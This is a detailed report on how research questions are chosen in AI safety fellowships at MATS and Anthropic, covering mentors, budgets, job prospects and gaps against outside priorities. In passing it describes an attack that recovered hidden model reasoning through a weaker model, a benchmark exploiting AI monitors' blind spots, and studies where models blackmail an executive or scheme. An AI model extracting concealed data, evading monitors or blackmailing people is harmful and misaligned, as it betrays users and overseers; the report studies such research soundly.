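The 2024 extension offers some evidence about projects that changed. About equal numbers of fellows had output that fell short of, met or exceeded their original goals. One said a research manager had helped turn half-formed ideas into a deeper understanding and solid results. Others valued help with setting directions and priorities. Research managers work for MATS, so they can influence a project in a lab-led stream without sharing the lab's interests.

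In another case, new fellows set out to extend an earlier fellow's research but weren't in touch with that person at first. An early conversation could have saved them several weeks. Questions can pass from one cohort to the next in this way, so the idea for a project may have come from neither the current mentor nor the current fellow.

Nobody left the 2024 extension early, but some projects may still have been dropped, because a fellow can abandon a question and stay in the programme. No fellow in a lab-led stream appears to have published a detailed account of abandoning a mentor's project. That may be because few fellows do it, but a fellow who hopes for a reference or a job also has little to gain from explaining publicly why a mentor's idea failed.

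### Why published papers are a biased sample

About a quarter of the fellows in the 2024 extension published no results, counting papers, blog posts and code. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its own fellows published, so its unpublished share could be larger. If projects that mentors propose are published at a different rate from those that fellows propose, the published papers will misrepresent who chooses the questions.

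In a hypothetical programme with 100 projects, mentors propose 70 and fellows propose 30. The mentors know which experiments are feasible, so 80% of their projects lead to a paper, compared with 40% of the fellows' projects. That makes 56 papers from mentors' ideas and 12 from fellows'. Someone who studied only the papers would conclude that fellows proposed 18% of the projects, when they actually proposed 30%.

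The bias could also run the other way. Mentors may approve a fellow's own proposal only if the fellow is unusually capable and the idea unusually good. If 90% of those projects and 60% of the mentors' projects led to papers, fellows would account for 27 of 69 papers, or 39%. Lindner has found that fellows usually get better results with a project from his list, which makes the first case more plausible for beginners, but he offered this as general advice and gave no publication rates.

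The projects traced here come from an even narrower group. Anthropic chose circuit tracing, agentic misalignment and subliminal learning as examples for prospective fellows, and a company will naturally pick projects that succeeded and that it likes. Projects that fit its interests less well, or that produced a modest negative result, are less likely to get an announcement or a follow-up publication, and the projects here could not have been traced without those documents.

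## How tools, deadlines and job prospects narrow the choice

Published papers don't show abandoned projects or questions that no mentor would have pitched. A fellow's project has to fit into a few months and a computing budget, rely mostly on models that outsiders can use, and produce something worth publishing. Mentors write their pitches with these requirements in mind, so they leave out many questions before Rosa sees a list.

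### Time and computing power

The table gives the terms for recent cohorts. In its call for winter 2027, MATS also promised housing, meals and travel.

| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month in technical tracks, up to $8,000 in others |
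| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |

A short programme favours questions that a quick experiment can answer. Rosa can send her 200 requests to three chatbots in an afternoon, notice that some of the requests make no sense, and send a corrected set the next day. She doesn't have time to find out whether office workers check an AI system's answers less carefully after using it for a year. In a 10-week cohort like the one MATS planned for autumn 2026, even a study that needs a hundred volunteers might take too long.

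Extensions help somewhat with this. MATS accepts over 80% of fellows into its extension, according to a later version of its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. But acceptance depends partly on early progress, so it is risky to choose a question that may yield nothing in the first two months. Anthropic mentioned a possible extension in its January 2026 job description but didn't say who might get one.

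Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, thinks there is still room for research that would normally take decades. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, he argued that AI systems may soon do much of that work quickly, so groundwork laid now could produce results sooner than it seems. That is a good reason for MATS to support a few such projects. It is a weaker reason for an individual fellow to choose one, because she still needs something to show by the end of the fellowship.

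Computing budgets are becoming less of a limit at MATS. In summer 2026, each fellow's computing budget was equivalent to $1,000 a week, and the winter 2027 maximum for technical tracks is nearly four times that. An Anthropic fellow gets about $60,000 for computing over four months, enough to run eight specialised AI chips day and night for about three and a half months if each chip costs $3 an hour.

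A fellow's budget is enough to retrain a small, openly available model many times with slight changes, so it favours questions about what causes a behaviour in small models. Fellows can't study how a change early in the training of a frontier-sized model affects the finished model, because one such run costs many times their budget.

### Public models and the expected paper

In the same job description, Anthropic told applicants that they would "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public APIs, which let outside programs send requests to a company's models. This favours comparisons between companies' models, since a fellow can run the same test on all of them. The agentic misalignment study, for example, compared 16 models from different companies.

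Outsiders can also study the interfaces themselves. AI companies often hide a model's step-by-step reasoning by encrypting it before sending it to users. MATS features a 2026 paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, in which the fellows Alexander Panfilov and Joachim Schaeffer and their colleagues recovered this reasoning. They passed the encrypted text to a weaker model from the same company and got it to write out the original. The attack worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The team decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning that people had left in public code collections and found 182 passwords or other credentials in them.

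Someone who relies on public tools can't find out which stage of Claude's training made it more or less honest, because only Anthropic has the intermediate versions of the model.

This limit also separates fellows' work from a lab's internal projects. Tom can't give Rosa an unfinished project that depends on his company's code or unreleased models, so he has to pitch a project an outsider could do. Other outsiders can then repeat the work, which they often can't do with a lab's internal research. The lab can still use the results. Anthropic, for example, built the fellow's method for blocking jailbreaks into its safeguards.

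Mentors can sometimes loosen these limits. Dan Valentine, a former MATS fellow who now works at Anthropic, recalls that his mentor, evidently Ethan Perez, got his team access to more models and a large computing budget. A mentor may be more willing to do this for a project he pitched than for one he only agreed to supervise. If so, a fellow with her own question has fewer models and a smaller computing budget, as well as less advice.

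Both programmes also expect results they can show. Expecting a paper favours work on striking effects that one set of experiments can demonstrate, such as a model blackmailing an executive. It discourages work on questions whose answers would be dangerous to publish, such as which step in making a pathogen AI models explain best. It also discourages careful replications, which take as long as new work and attract less attention. Anthropic does accept public outputs other than papers, and *circuit-tracer* shows that a software tool can be a successful project.

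MATS's home page lists more than 220 publications, with over 19,000 citations, as part of its record. A programme that advertises citations has some reason to welcome popular topics, because more researchers can cite the work. MATS also says it aims for a varied portfolio, which gives it a reason to support less popular topics too.

### Jobs at Anthropic

A fellow may also choose a question with the next job in mind. Anthropic currently reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. In an earlier version of the announcement, it reported that over 40% of its first cohort had joined.

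Other figures concern offers, which fellows can turn down, so the share who receive offers can be higher than the share who accept. In January 2026, Anthropic told applicants that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. In a May 2026 job description, it gave a range of 25 to 50%. The published figures cover different groups of cohorts, so readers can't use them to calculate how many fellows decline.

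Although the percentage is lower, the number of fellows who have joined Anthropic must be several times larger than it was after the pilot. Anthropic sought 10 to 15 fellows for the pilot, and 40% of them would be four to six people. It has now had 200 fellows, and 35% of them would be 70, though some may not have finished yet.

Anthropic told applicants in January that strong performance could indicate a good fit for the company, and it listed interest in a full-time role there among the signs of a suitable candidate. It doesn't guarantee anyone an offer, but a fellow who wants to stay spends the four months working in front of possible future colleagues.

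Suppose Rosa could study either how chatbots behave under test or whether a government inspector could rely on such tests. If she likes both questions about equally and wants to join Tom's team, she will probably pick the first without Tom saying anything, because his colleagues can judge it and might use it. But her choice would look the same if she had applied to Anthropic because she already cared about its questions. No survey of fellows in either programme appears to have asked whether job prospects changed anyone's project.

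Employers' needs also affect the choice of question. MATS distinguishes "connectors", who define new research agendas, from "iterators", who develop existing agendas through experiments, and "amplifiers", who help teams grow. According to Cognitive Revolution's summary of the interview with Kidd, AI safety organisations have historically wanted iterators most. A fellow who carried out a mentor's idea well would therefore have had the more marketable experience. Demand is starting to shift, partly because AI coding agents are taking over some of the engineering, and the ability to choose a good question may become more valuable.

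### Where MATS alumni work

MATS doesn't appear to have published the number of alumni at each employer. It reports on its home page that 75% of alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The page also lists 24 organisations that have hired them, starting with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as four academic groups. MATS had earlier given the share in the field as about 80%. In one notice, it specified that this figure covered people who had finished before 2025, so the drop may only reflect newer alumni who are still looking for work.

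The unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey doesn't give a usable figure for the share of alumni at frontier labs. One table has a "frontier lab" column with figures from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort, but the analysis doesn't define the term. For one cohort, the table lists 100% of respondents at an AI safety organisation and 91% at a frontier lab, so the categories must overlap. The survey also overrepresents successful alumni.

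The older figures suggest that many fellows didn't go straight into a lab. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 61% of those fellows were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and a third were doing independent research. Independent researchers usually answer to a funder rather than an employer. Lab jobs aren't always in safety research. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni described their work as AI capabilities, and two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

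A mentor's good opinion is valuable even to fellows who don't want to join the mentor's lab. In the 2025 survey, 21 respondents credited MATS with getting them a mentor's reference and 24 with professional connections, compared with 32 who named better research skills. References also matter in MATS's own admissions. An unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026) found that references from AI safety organisations predicted success in the selection process better than other types of reference. So a fellow who hopes for a reference has a reason to choose a project her mentor likes, wherever the mentor works.

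### When does it pay to direct researchers?

Economists have studied a similar trade-off between universities and companies. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) assumes that universities promise scientists control over their projects, while in companies a manager decides what they work on.

In their model, a product takes several stages of research and is worth *V* if every stage succeeds and nothing otherwise. At each stage, a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability *p*, or an alternative one, which may be more interesting but never advances the product. Scientists learn which strategy they prefer only after seeing the problem, and they prefer the practical one with probability *α*. Having to follow the strategy they don't prefer is as bad for them as losing an amount of money *z*.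 Every scientist could earn *R* in another profession.

A university pays *R* and lets scientists choose their strategy, so a stage succeeds with probability *αp*. A company always orders the practical strategy, which raises the probability to *p*, but it must pay *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*. Scientists who choose a university to keep control over their work forgo the extra (1 − *α*)*z* in wages.

With one scientist at the last stage, the company's expected gain is *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z* and the university's is *αpV* − *R*. The company does better if (1 − *α*)*pV* is greater than (1 − *α*)*z*, which simplifies to:

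*pV* > *z*

So directing a scientist to do practical work is worthwhile when the expected value of the work is greater than what the scientist loses by having to do it unwillingly. At an earlier stage, the value of reaching the next stage replaces *V*. That value is lower because more can still go wrong, so freedom tends to be better early in a line of research and direction tends to be better late.

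An invented example shows the switch. With amounts in thousands of dollars, *R* is 100, *z* is 250, *α* is 0.9, *p* is 0.5 and *V* is 1,050. The university then pays 100 and the company pays 125.

| Stage | University's expected gain | Company's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,050 − 100 = 372.5 | 0.5 × 1,050 − 125 = 400 |
| Second to last | 0.9 × 0.5 × 400 − 100 = 80 | 0.5 × 400 − 125 = 75 |

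At the last stage, *pV* is 525, well above 250, so the company does better. One stage earlier, success is worth only 400, the gain from running the last stage in the best way. Half of that is 200, which is below 250, so the university does better.

Aghion and colleagues then allow the alternative strategy to open up new lines of research, whose expected value is added to *z* on the right-hand side of the condition. If that value were 300 in the example, the threshold at the last stage would rise from 250 to 550, and freedom would be the better choice there too. A company would still order the practical strategy, because the new lines are too far from a payoff to be worth its higher wages. In the model, the same idea therefore leads to a narrower range of further work in a company than in a university.

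The wage gap has some support. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Stern, who compared several job offers made to the same new biology PhDs. Jobs that gave scientists some freedom over their research, or encouraged them to publish, paid roughly 20 to 30% less. Aghion and colleagues think the true value of freedom may be higher, because the comparison leaves out people who would never work for a company.

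### How well the model fits a fellowship

Some of the model's assumptions fit these fellowships well. Fellows often can't tell which project they will enjoy until they have tried it, which is why the Anthropic stream at MATS has a trial week. Much alignment research is also many steps from practical use. Under the model, freedom suits a question such as how to define agency precisely, while direction is better suited to a defence that a lab could install within months.

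In another version of the model, managers need time and effort to learn enough about a project to direct it. If they don't make that effort, the scientist decides in practice. Tom's situation is similar, since he has the final say but sees Rosa for only an hour a week. Managers also make more effort as a project gets closer to its payoff, so Tom might leave Rosa alone in week three and get closely involved when the paper is nearly ready.

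Anthropic pays $3,850 a week, while MATS's winter 2027 stipend comes to about $1,480 a week plus housing and meals. The difference is weak evidence that fellows are paid extra to work on Anthropic's priorities, because MATS advertises the same stipend whether the mentor assigns the project or the fellow proposes it. MATS has far more applicants than places, so it doesn't need to pay extra to fill the directed ones. Fellows may also accept direction now in exchange for a better job later, which a stipend wouldn't reflect.

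The model also leaves out training. Its scientists already know how to do research, and the practical strategy is equally likely to succeed whoever chose it. So the model can't account for David Lindner's view that newcomers do better with a mentor's question, or for what they learn by choosing their own. A fellowship also has no obvious *V*, since most safety research doesn't end in a product with a price.

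Job offers may be the closest match to the small bonus in Aghion and colleagues' model of a university. Some scientists in the model only mildly dislike the practical strategy, and others dislike it strongly. The bonus wins over the first group and leaves the second free to choose, which in the early stages of research can work better than either complete freedom or a manager's orders. The chance of a job could likewise sway Rosa if she were nearly indifferent between two questions, but probably not if she had wanted to work on one of them for years.

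### What sponsors do in other sciences

Health research offers more evidence than AI does on whether sponsors influence the choice of questions. For their scoping review, *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) searched three databases for studies in any field, up to September 2017. They excluded studies that dealt only with sponsors' influence on methods, results or conclusions. A scoping review maps the available evidence without combining it into one estimate.

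Of the 36 articles found, 19 compared research topics by sponsor at one point in time and showed that industry tends to favour products, processes and activities that can be sold. Seven used companies' internal documents, which described strategies to reshape whole fields by funding topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that a sponsor could influence their priorities. Fabbri told the University of Sydney (2018) that the preference for marketable topics was common to many fields.

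The imbalance can be large in food research. Another study by Fabbri and colleagues, cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, found that 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry focused on lack of physical activity and 10% on highly processed foods. A company that sells processed food has an obvious reason to prefer research on physical activity, though both topics affect health and research on either could be sound.

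*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites research both for and against the claim that commercial ties change what academics study, and points out that interviews and surveys can miss influences that researchers haven't noticed themselves. The evidence on alcohol is weaker still. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a systematic review, collects many scientists' concerns about the industry's effect on research agendas, but these are opinions rather than measurements.

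The 19 comparisons show that sponsored research covers different topics, but a sponsor can produce that difference by funding people who were already interested in those topics. Any study of fellows has the same weakness. Only the internal documents give direct evidence of an intention to change a field, and nothing similar about either fellowship appears to be public.

The analogy fits Anthropic's programme better than MATS, since Anthropic pays its fellows. At MATS, the labs' influence comes through mentors rather than money, and a mentor may sincerely think his question is the most important one available, as many industry scientists do.

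The labs also differ from food companies in what they let people study. Anthropic's fellows published the blackmail results for Claude, which draw attention to a problem with the company's own product. A commercial preference might instead favour problems that a lab can fix over those whose answer might be to delay a model or not build it. That preference would be hard to detect from a list of topics, because a technique that makes a model safer usually also makes it easier to sell.

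## How closely fellows' topics match lab priorities

Nearly every project in Anthropic's own fellowship will match Anthropic's priorities, because the company's researchers pitch the projects and the company expects them to fit. Suppose a lab's researchers pitch 40 projects, all in the six areas on the lab's published list. Whichever 20 the fellows choose, all 20 will match the list. That would be true whether the fellows had always wanted to work on these topics or would all have preferred others. The areas are also broad. For example, almost any project on attacking or defending an AI system could count as AI security.

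A better test compares fellows' topics with priorities set by people outside the labs. Suppose outsiders name several areas that get too little work, and 4 of the 20 lab-mentored projects fall in them. If 4 of 20 projects under other mentors also do, lab mentors seem to make no difference. If 10 of the 20 do, lab mentors may be steering fellows away from those areas, or fellows who care about them may be applying elsewhere. This test needs a full list of projects from both groups, which neither programme appears to have published.

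### Projects by Anthropic fellows

On its page for safety fellows, Anthropic refers readers to its *Alignment Science Blog* for a full list of fellows' projects. But the blog's index, in a copy dated 9 August 2026, doesn't distinguish fellows' posts from staff posts. It also omits three projects that Anthropic presents as fellows' work on the page for applicants: circuit tracing, the first agentic misalignment study and the study of blockchain contracts.

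Anthropic or the researchers themselves link 11 safety projects to the fellowship. Anthropic names nine on its page for applicants, in the copy dated 21 November 2026, and the other two are the sequel on agentic misalignment and the study of model specifications. Three of the 11 have not come up earlier in this report. SLEIGHT-Bench is a collection of transcripts that exploit the blind spots of AI monitors. Model spec midtraining teaches a model the content of its specification before the rest of its alignment training. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research.

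The table groups projects by the areas that Anthropic names for its safety fellows and counts each project once. Projects that Anthropic's page lists under a heading stay under that heading, and the others go in the area closest to their published summary.

| Area | Projects | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | 3 | Both agentic misalignment studies; subliminal learning |
| AI security | 2 | Blockchain contracts; rapid response to jailbreaks |
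| Mechanistic interpretability | 1 | Circuit tracing |
| Adversarial robustness and AI control | 1 | SLEIGHT-Bench |
| Scalable oversight | 1 | TASTE |
| Model welfare | 0 | – |
| None of these | 3 | Petri; model specifications; model spec midtraining |

Several of these placements are doubtful. Anthropic lists the rapid response method under security, but blocking jailbreaks usually counts as robustness work. The blog's post on rapid response is also from November 2024, a month before Anthropic announced the fellowship, so the fellow either built a later version or worked with Anthropic under an earlier arrangement. TASTE fits scalable oversight only because research proposals are hard to judge. The study of how AI affects people's skills isn't in the table because it isn't about making AI systems safe.

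Three of the 11 projects fit none of the named areas because of how Anthropic labels those areas, not because the fellows worked outside the lab's priorities. One, Petri, tests how well aligned a model is, a research direction that Anthropic's Alignment Science team recommends. The other two are about how companies specify their models' behaviour.

These 11 projects are probably a small part of the total. If over 65% of more than 200 fellows have published, that is more than 130 people, though many will have shared a paper. Anthropic also picked most of the 11 as examples to attract applicants, so the projects may not be typical.

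The blog index is broader but less precise. It lists 37 posts from July 2025 to July 2026, not counting a call for applications, and only six of them are among the 11 projects. Going by titles and one-line summaries, seven posts mention auditing, one is about groups of AI agents working together, and none mentions welfare.

Many of the other 31 posts may also be fellows' work. In a 2025 job advertisement for someone to run the fellowship, Anthropic said that collaborations through it and similar programmes had recently led to most of the Alignment Science team's papers. Comparing fellows' topics with the team's is therefore partly circular, because the team's papers will resemble fellows' work if fellows help write most of them. Fellows may also have changed the team's interests as well as followed them.

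Anthropic has better data than this. Baig and colleagues started building their test from 93 research proposals that people had written and presented in the fellowship. The company could sort those proposals by topic.

### Lab-led and other streams at MATS

A similar count of MATS papers isn't possible from public information. MATS describes its research page as a selection of highlights. Its directory of fellows gives each paper's authors, date and citations, but not the stream it came from. Some of the dates are also unreliable, since MATS had listed papers under future dates.

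Three recent entries on one fellow's page show how varied the papers are. One updates forecasts of when AI systems will surpass people, another tests whether AI models comply with US employment law, and the third looks for hidden tendencies in language models. Alex Cloud, who worked on subliminal learning as an Anthropic fellow, co-wrote the third, but it is unclear from the entry whether he did so as a fellow or a mentor. Sorting such papers into lab-led and other streams would mostly be guesswork.

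The mentors' stated interests are easier to count. MATS gives each of the 11 mentors in its Anthropic stream one or more subject tags.

| Subject tag | Mentors with this tag |
|---|---|
| Misalignment science | 10 |
| AI control and monitoring | 9 |
| Capability and propensity evaluations | 5 |
| Adversarial robustness and safeguards | 5 |
| Interpretability | 3 |
| AI welfare | 2 |
| Alignment training methods | 2 |
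| AI systems security | 1 |

Nearly all the mentors study how models become misaligned, and most also study how to control such models. A fellow interested in either subject would have many possible supervisors, but a fellow who wanted to secure the computers that run AI systems would have only Nicholas Carlini. However, mentors' subject tags describe their general interests, and a mentor with four tags may pitch projects in only one of those subjects.

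The joint Google DeepMind stream is narrower. All 22 example directions that MATS published for it concern risk from scheming AI. Ten aim to find out how serious the risk is, such as by testing whether models can reason deceptively or evade monitoring. The other 12 aim to reduce it, mainly by improving or stress-testing methods for catching a scheming model. The mentors had already advised many of these projects, so the list reflects past work as well as plans.

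Fellows in the joint stream could therefore choose among many projects, but all of them fell under the broad problem of scheming. Scheming is only part of Google DeepMind's safety research and of its work with MATS fellows, since Neel Nanda runs a separate interpretability stream. Fellows who applied to the joint stream knew its subject in advance.

Seven of the other streams in MATS's autumn 2026 list have descriptions that mention no frontier lab as the mentors' employer. Two of these, on scheming and on cybersecurity benchmarks, overlap with the lab-led streams. The other five have quite different subjects. Three deal with biological threats, one is about forecasting how AI development may unfold, and one is ARC's attempt to explain neural networks mathematically. The mentor of one biosecurity stream wants to calculate which measures against pandemics give the best value once AI makes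 it easier to create a pathogen. Neither the Anthropic stream nor the joint Google DeepMind stream lists anything similar.

The seven streams aren't a representative sample. Including Redwood's stream, which works on AI control as most of the Anthropic mentors do, would make the two groups look more alike. But the seven do show that MATS fellows can find subjects outside the lab-led streams' usual range by applying to other streams.

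### What the labs left out in 2024

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think-tank, has twice tried to find the gaps in AI safety research. The earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and put each paper in whichever of 11 categories fit best.

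About 39% of the papers were on improving human feedback in training, and 24% were on mechanistic interpretability. Two papers were on "safety by design", the search for kinds of AI that are safer from the start than today's, and one was on model organisms. None were on AI control or multi-agent safety, which is about risks that arise when AI systems interact, for instance if two of them collude.

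Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation or make its products more useful. They predicted that companies would have little reason to do more on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. Publishing work on model organisms, which are deliberately flawed models, could alarm the public, for instance, or create legal liability. They thought control research had better prospects if outsiders first showed it was promising.

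Two of these areas, control and model organisms, have since become central to lab-mentored fellowships. Anthropic names both among its fellows' research areas, and control is a large part of the Google DeepMind stream's list. The prediction about control was right. Redwood developed the approach outside the labs, and Google DeepMind later endorsed it. The prediction about model organisms looks too pessimistic, at least for Anthropic, though Delaney and colleagues said that Anthropic had pioneered the method and might continue with it.

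A fellow who chose AI control under a lab mentor in 2024 would have been working on a topic the labs had published almost nothing about. By 2026, the same choice would have looked like following the lab's agenda. A lab priority can also start as an outsider's idea, so a match between a fellow's topic and the lab's priorities doesn't show that the lab's staff thought of the topic first.

The paper counts are rough. They leave out unpublished work and papers whose first author worked elsewhere, unless a company had put them on its website. They also miss some relevant DeepMind research on multi-agent systems. MATS mentor Arthur Conmy checked the part of the data he knew best and estimated that the study missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability output from that period. He gave this estimate in a comment under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study.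 Correcting errors of that size could turn a zero into a small number, but it is unlikely to change which areas had the most papers.

### What experts wanted in 2025

A count of papers shows how much work an area gets but not how much it deserves. In a later IAPS study, *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical topics, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits, so some may have been lab staff.

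Respondents rated each topic from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant how much solving the problem would reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages. The top topic, predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow, scored 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25 out of a possible 25.

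Six of the ten highest-ranked topics were about better tests for dangerous capabilities, including those related to weapons and cyberattacks. Tests for deception and scheming came third, and monitoring AI agents came fourth. Much of the work in the lab-led streams therefore fits these experts' priorities. The Google DeepMind list covers a narrow range of topics, but the experts ranked those topics highly.

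The match is weaker elsewhere. Anthropic no longer names dangerous capability evaluations as an area for safety fellows, although the blockchain study was in effect a test of one such capability. Three multi-agent topics were among the experts' top 11, and O'Brien and colleagues recommended funding test environments for multi-agent systems, but lab-mentored fellows have few visible multi-agent projects. Google DeepMind includes preventing collusion between AI systems, a multi-agent problem, among its 22 directions, but treats it as part of controlling a scheming model.

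Another group of topics scored high on importance and low on tractability. Controlling access to AI systems had the largest gap, with 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, an agenda from the AI security company Irregular, describes a similar pattern. The most important security priorities tend to need large institutions, governments or deep technical research, while the most cost-effective ones are shared resources, testing protocols and incident response methods. A fellow with four months could contribute to a shared resource but could hardly secure a lab's supply chain. If fellows aren't working on the hardest security problems, lab priorities may have little to do with it.

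The rankings rest on very few answers. Only three people rated the importance of the top topic, and O'Brien and colleagues left 29 topics out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated each one. Two of the 15 topics they listed as most promising, including one of the multi-agent topics, scored below their own cut-off of 4 for tractability. They mainly invited people who had written important papers on each topic, and these people may rate their own field highly. O'Brien and colleagues omitted governance research and describe the results as directional.

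More answers might not have produced agreement, either. When Baig and colleagues asked experienced safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals, the researchers' preferences between proposals initially agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After pairs of researchers discussed their disagreements, agreement rose to 68% for preferences they felt strongly about. If experts differ this much about individual proposals, any mentor's list will look badly chosen to some of them.

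### The latest yearly review

The most detailed survey of the field is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series by Arb Research. The reviewers went through papers, forum posts and a year of Twitter posts, then sorted about 800 links by research agenda. They spent roughly two hours on each entry and warn that they aren't specialists in most of the subjects.

The number of outputs varies widely between agendas. Attempts to attack current models and provoke bad behaviour had 57 outputs, sparse coding, an interpretability method, had 44, and AI control had 22. The two agendas on aligning several AI systems at once had 12 each, so multi-agent safety no longer looked empty. Guaranteed-safe AI, a form of safety by design, had five, and defences against poisoned training data had three. On the review's website, *Orthodox Problems* links 24 agendas to the difficulty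 of specifying human values but only six to building AI systems that accept being corrected or shut down.

Some lab mentors do offer projects in areas with few outputs. One of Google DeepMind's directions is to build an environment or dataset for studying defences against data poisoning, an area with only those three outputs. But fewer outputs don't necessarily mean more neglect. An agenda may have few because it is new, because it produces long proofs instead of short papers, or because most researchers consider it unpromising. The review also gives rough staffing estimates, but its range for *Weak-to-strong generalization*, 2 to 20 full-time researchers, is too wide to help rank agendas by neglect.

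The review has the same bias as the fellowships, since its writers admit that it mostly covers work on problems one can already write a paper about. It also contains errors. A reader from AE Studio reported that a language model appeared to have invented the titles of all three outputs listed in the entry on the studio's approach. The reviewers said that they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models.

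The table compares the outside evidence with the lab-mentored projects and directions that can be identified.

| Area | Outside evidence | In lab-mentored fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| AI control | No company papers in IAPS's 2024 study | A main subject for both labs' MATS streams |
| Model organisms | One company paper in 2024 | Three of the 11 identified Anthropic projects |
| Multi-agent safety | No company papers in 2024; high ratings from experts in 2025 | One Google DeepMind direction; one post on Anthropic's blog, possibly by staff |
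| Safety by design | Two company papers in 2024; few outputs on guaranteed-safe AI in 2025 | None found |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Six of the experts' top ten topics | Some projects, but no longer a named area for Anthropic's safety fellows |
| Securing AI infrastructure | Important but hard to advance with $10 million | None found among the identified projects |

Lab-mentored fellows have done a lot of work in two areas that were nearly empty in 2024, but apparently very little in two others. Safety by design is the clearest mismatch. Delaney and colleagues thought its long timescale would deter companies, and it would also be a poor fit for a short fellowship, so both the labs' interests and the programmes' length would discourage fellows from working on it.

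The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government funder outside the labs, chose a broader mix of topics. Its Alignment Project selected 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The institute supports established research teams as well as newcomers, and it judged proposals partly on their relevance to its own aims. Still, the variety suggests that many researchers have alignment questions that wouldn't fit easily into a lab-led stream.

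### AI welfare

AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, is hard to classify because it seems to be both a lab priority and a neglected subject. Anthropic listed it among the research areas for its pilot. In a later job description, Anthropic defined the work as understanding potential AI welfare better and developing related evaluations and mitigations.

Anthropic also provides mentors. Kyle Fish leads its model welfare work and co-founded Eleos AI Research, an organisation in the same field. He and Sam Bowman, who leads a group on alignment and welfare, are the two mentors tagged AI welfare in the Anthropic stream at MATS. The joint Google DeepMind stream lists no direction on AI welfare, and none of the seven other MATS streams described above mentions it.

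The outside maps can't show how neglected AI welfare is. Delaney and colleagues had no category for it. O'Brien and colleagues defined importance by deaths and economic damage, so preventing suffering in AI systems would not count toward a project's importance. The yearly review excludes AI rights. Someone who relied on these maps to find gaps would miss the subject, even though very few people appear to work on it. Judging whether it gets too little work also depends on how likely it is that AI systems can be harmed, which experts disagree about.

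Suppose Rosa joins Anthropic's programme and wants to test whether a chatbot's apparent dislike of certain tasks stays the same when she rewords the question. Fish agrees to supervise her. Her project matches the lab's list, so a simple count would record it as following lab priorities. She may also be one of the few people studying the question. If Anthropic dropped the area, she might have more trouble finding a mentor than a fellow who wanted to study scheming would, because several other organisations could supervise that.

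Listing a topic doesn't guarantee much work on it, though. None of the 11 identified projects is about welfare, and neither is any post in the blog index, judging by the titles and summaries. Fellows may have published such work elsewhere, or it may still be unfinished. Welfare is also missing from the Alignment Science team's recommended directions. Anthropic can be more interested in AI welfare than most other organisations and still give it a small share of its mentors' time.

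Lab support may also leave gaps within model welfare research. A company can act fairly cheaply on a finding that its models prefer to end abusive conversations, but a fellow's finding that ordinary training might harm the models would be much more expensive to address. There is no evidence that Anthropic has discouraged research on the second question, but a count of projects by research area wouldn't show whether it had, because both projects would be listed under "model welfare".

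## Whether lab-chosen projects displace neglected questions

Lab-mentored fellows appear to do little work on several subjects that outside experts consider important. How much this matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Rosa would have spent the summer at a software company, joining Tom's project didn't take her away from a neglected question. But if she dropped her own idea about multi-agent safety to join his stream, that neglected subject lost a researcher. Her work might also have added little to Tom's project, if his team would have done it without her.

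### The case for letting mentors choose

Some evidence from MATS fits David Lindner's view that newcomers do better with a mentor's project. Halfway through the summer 2023 research phase, each fellow wrote a plan that described a threat from AI, explained how research could reduce it, and set out a project. The average grade was 74 out of 100. According to MATS, fellows tended to lose more points on the threat and the explanation than on the project, so they seemed better at planning research than at explaining why it was worth doing. Lack of effort may explain some of the low grades, because some fellows didn't need the plan for an extension and some mentors told their fellows to give it low priority.

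One reader of MATS's results pointed out that a fellow whose mentor hands over ready-made projects may produce great work without learning to form new ideas. Fellows in that cohort rated their improvement in technical skills at 7.2 out of 10, in adjusting a research direction independently at 6.9, and in explaining how their research would reduce risk at 5.9. The three questions used different scales, so the gaps are only suggestive. Some mentors do teach research judgement deliberately, by telling fellows to change direction often and worry less about results.

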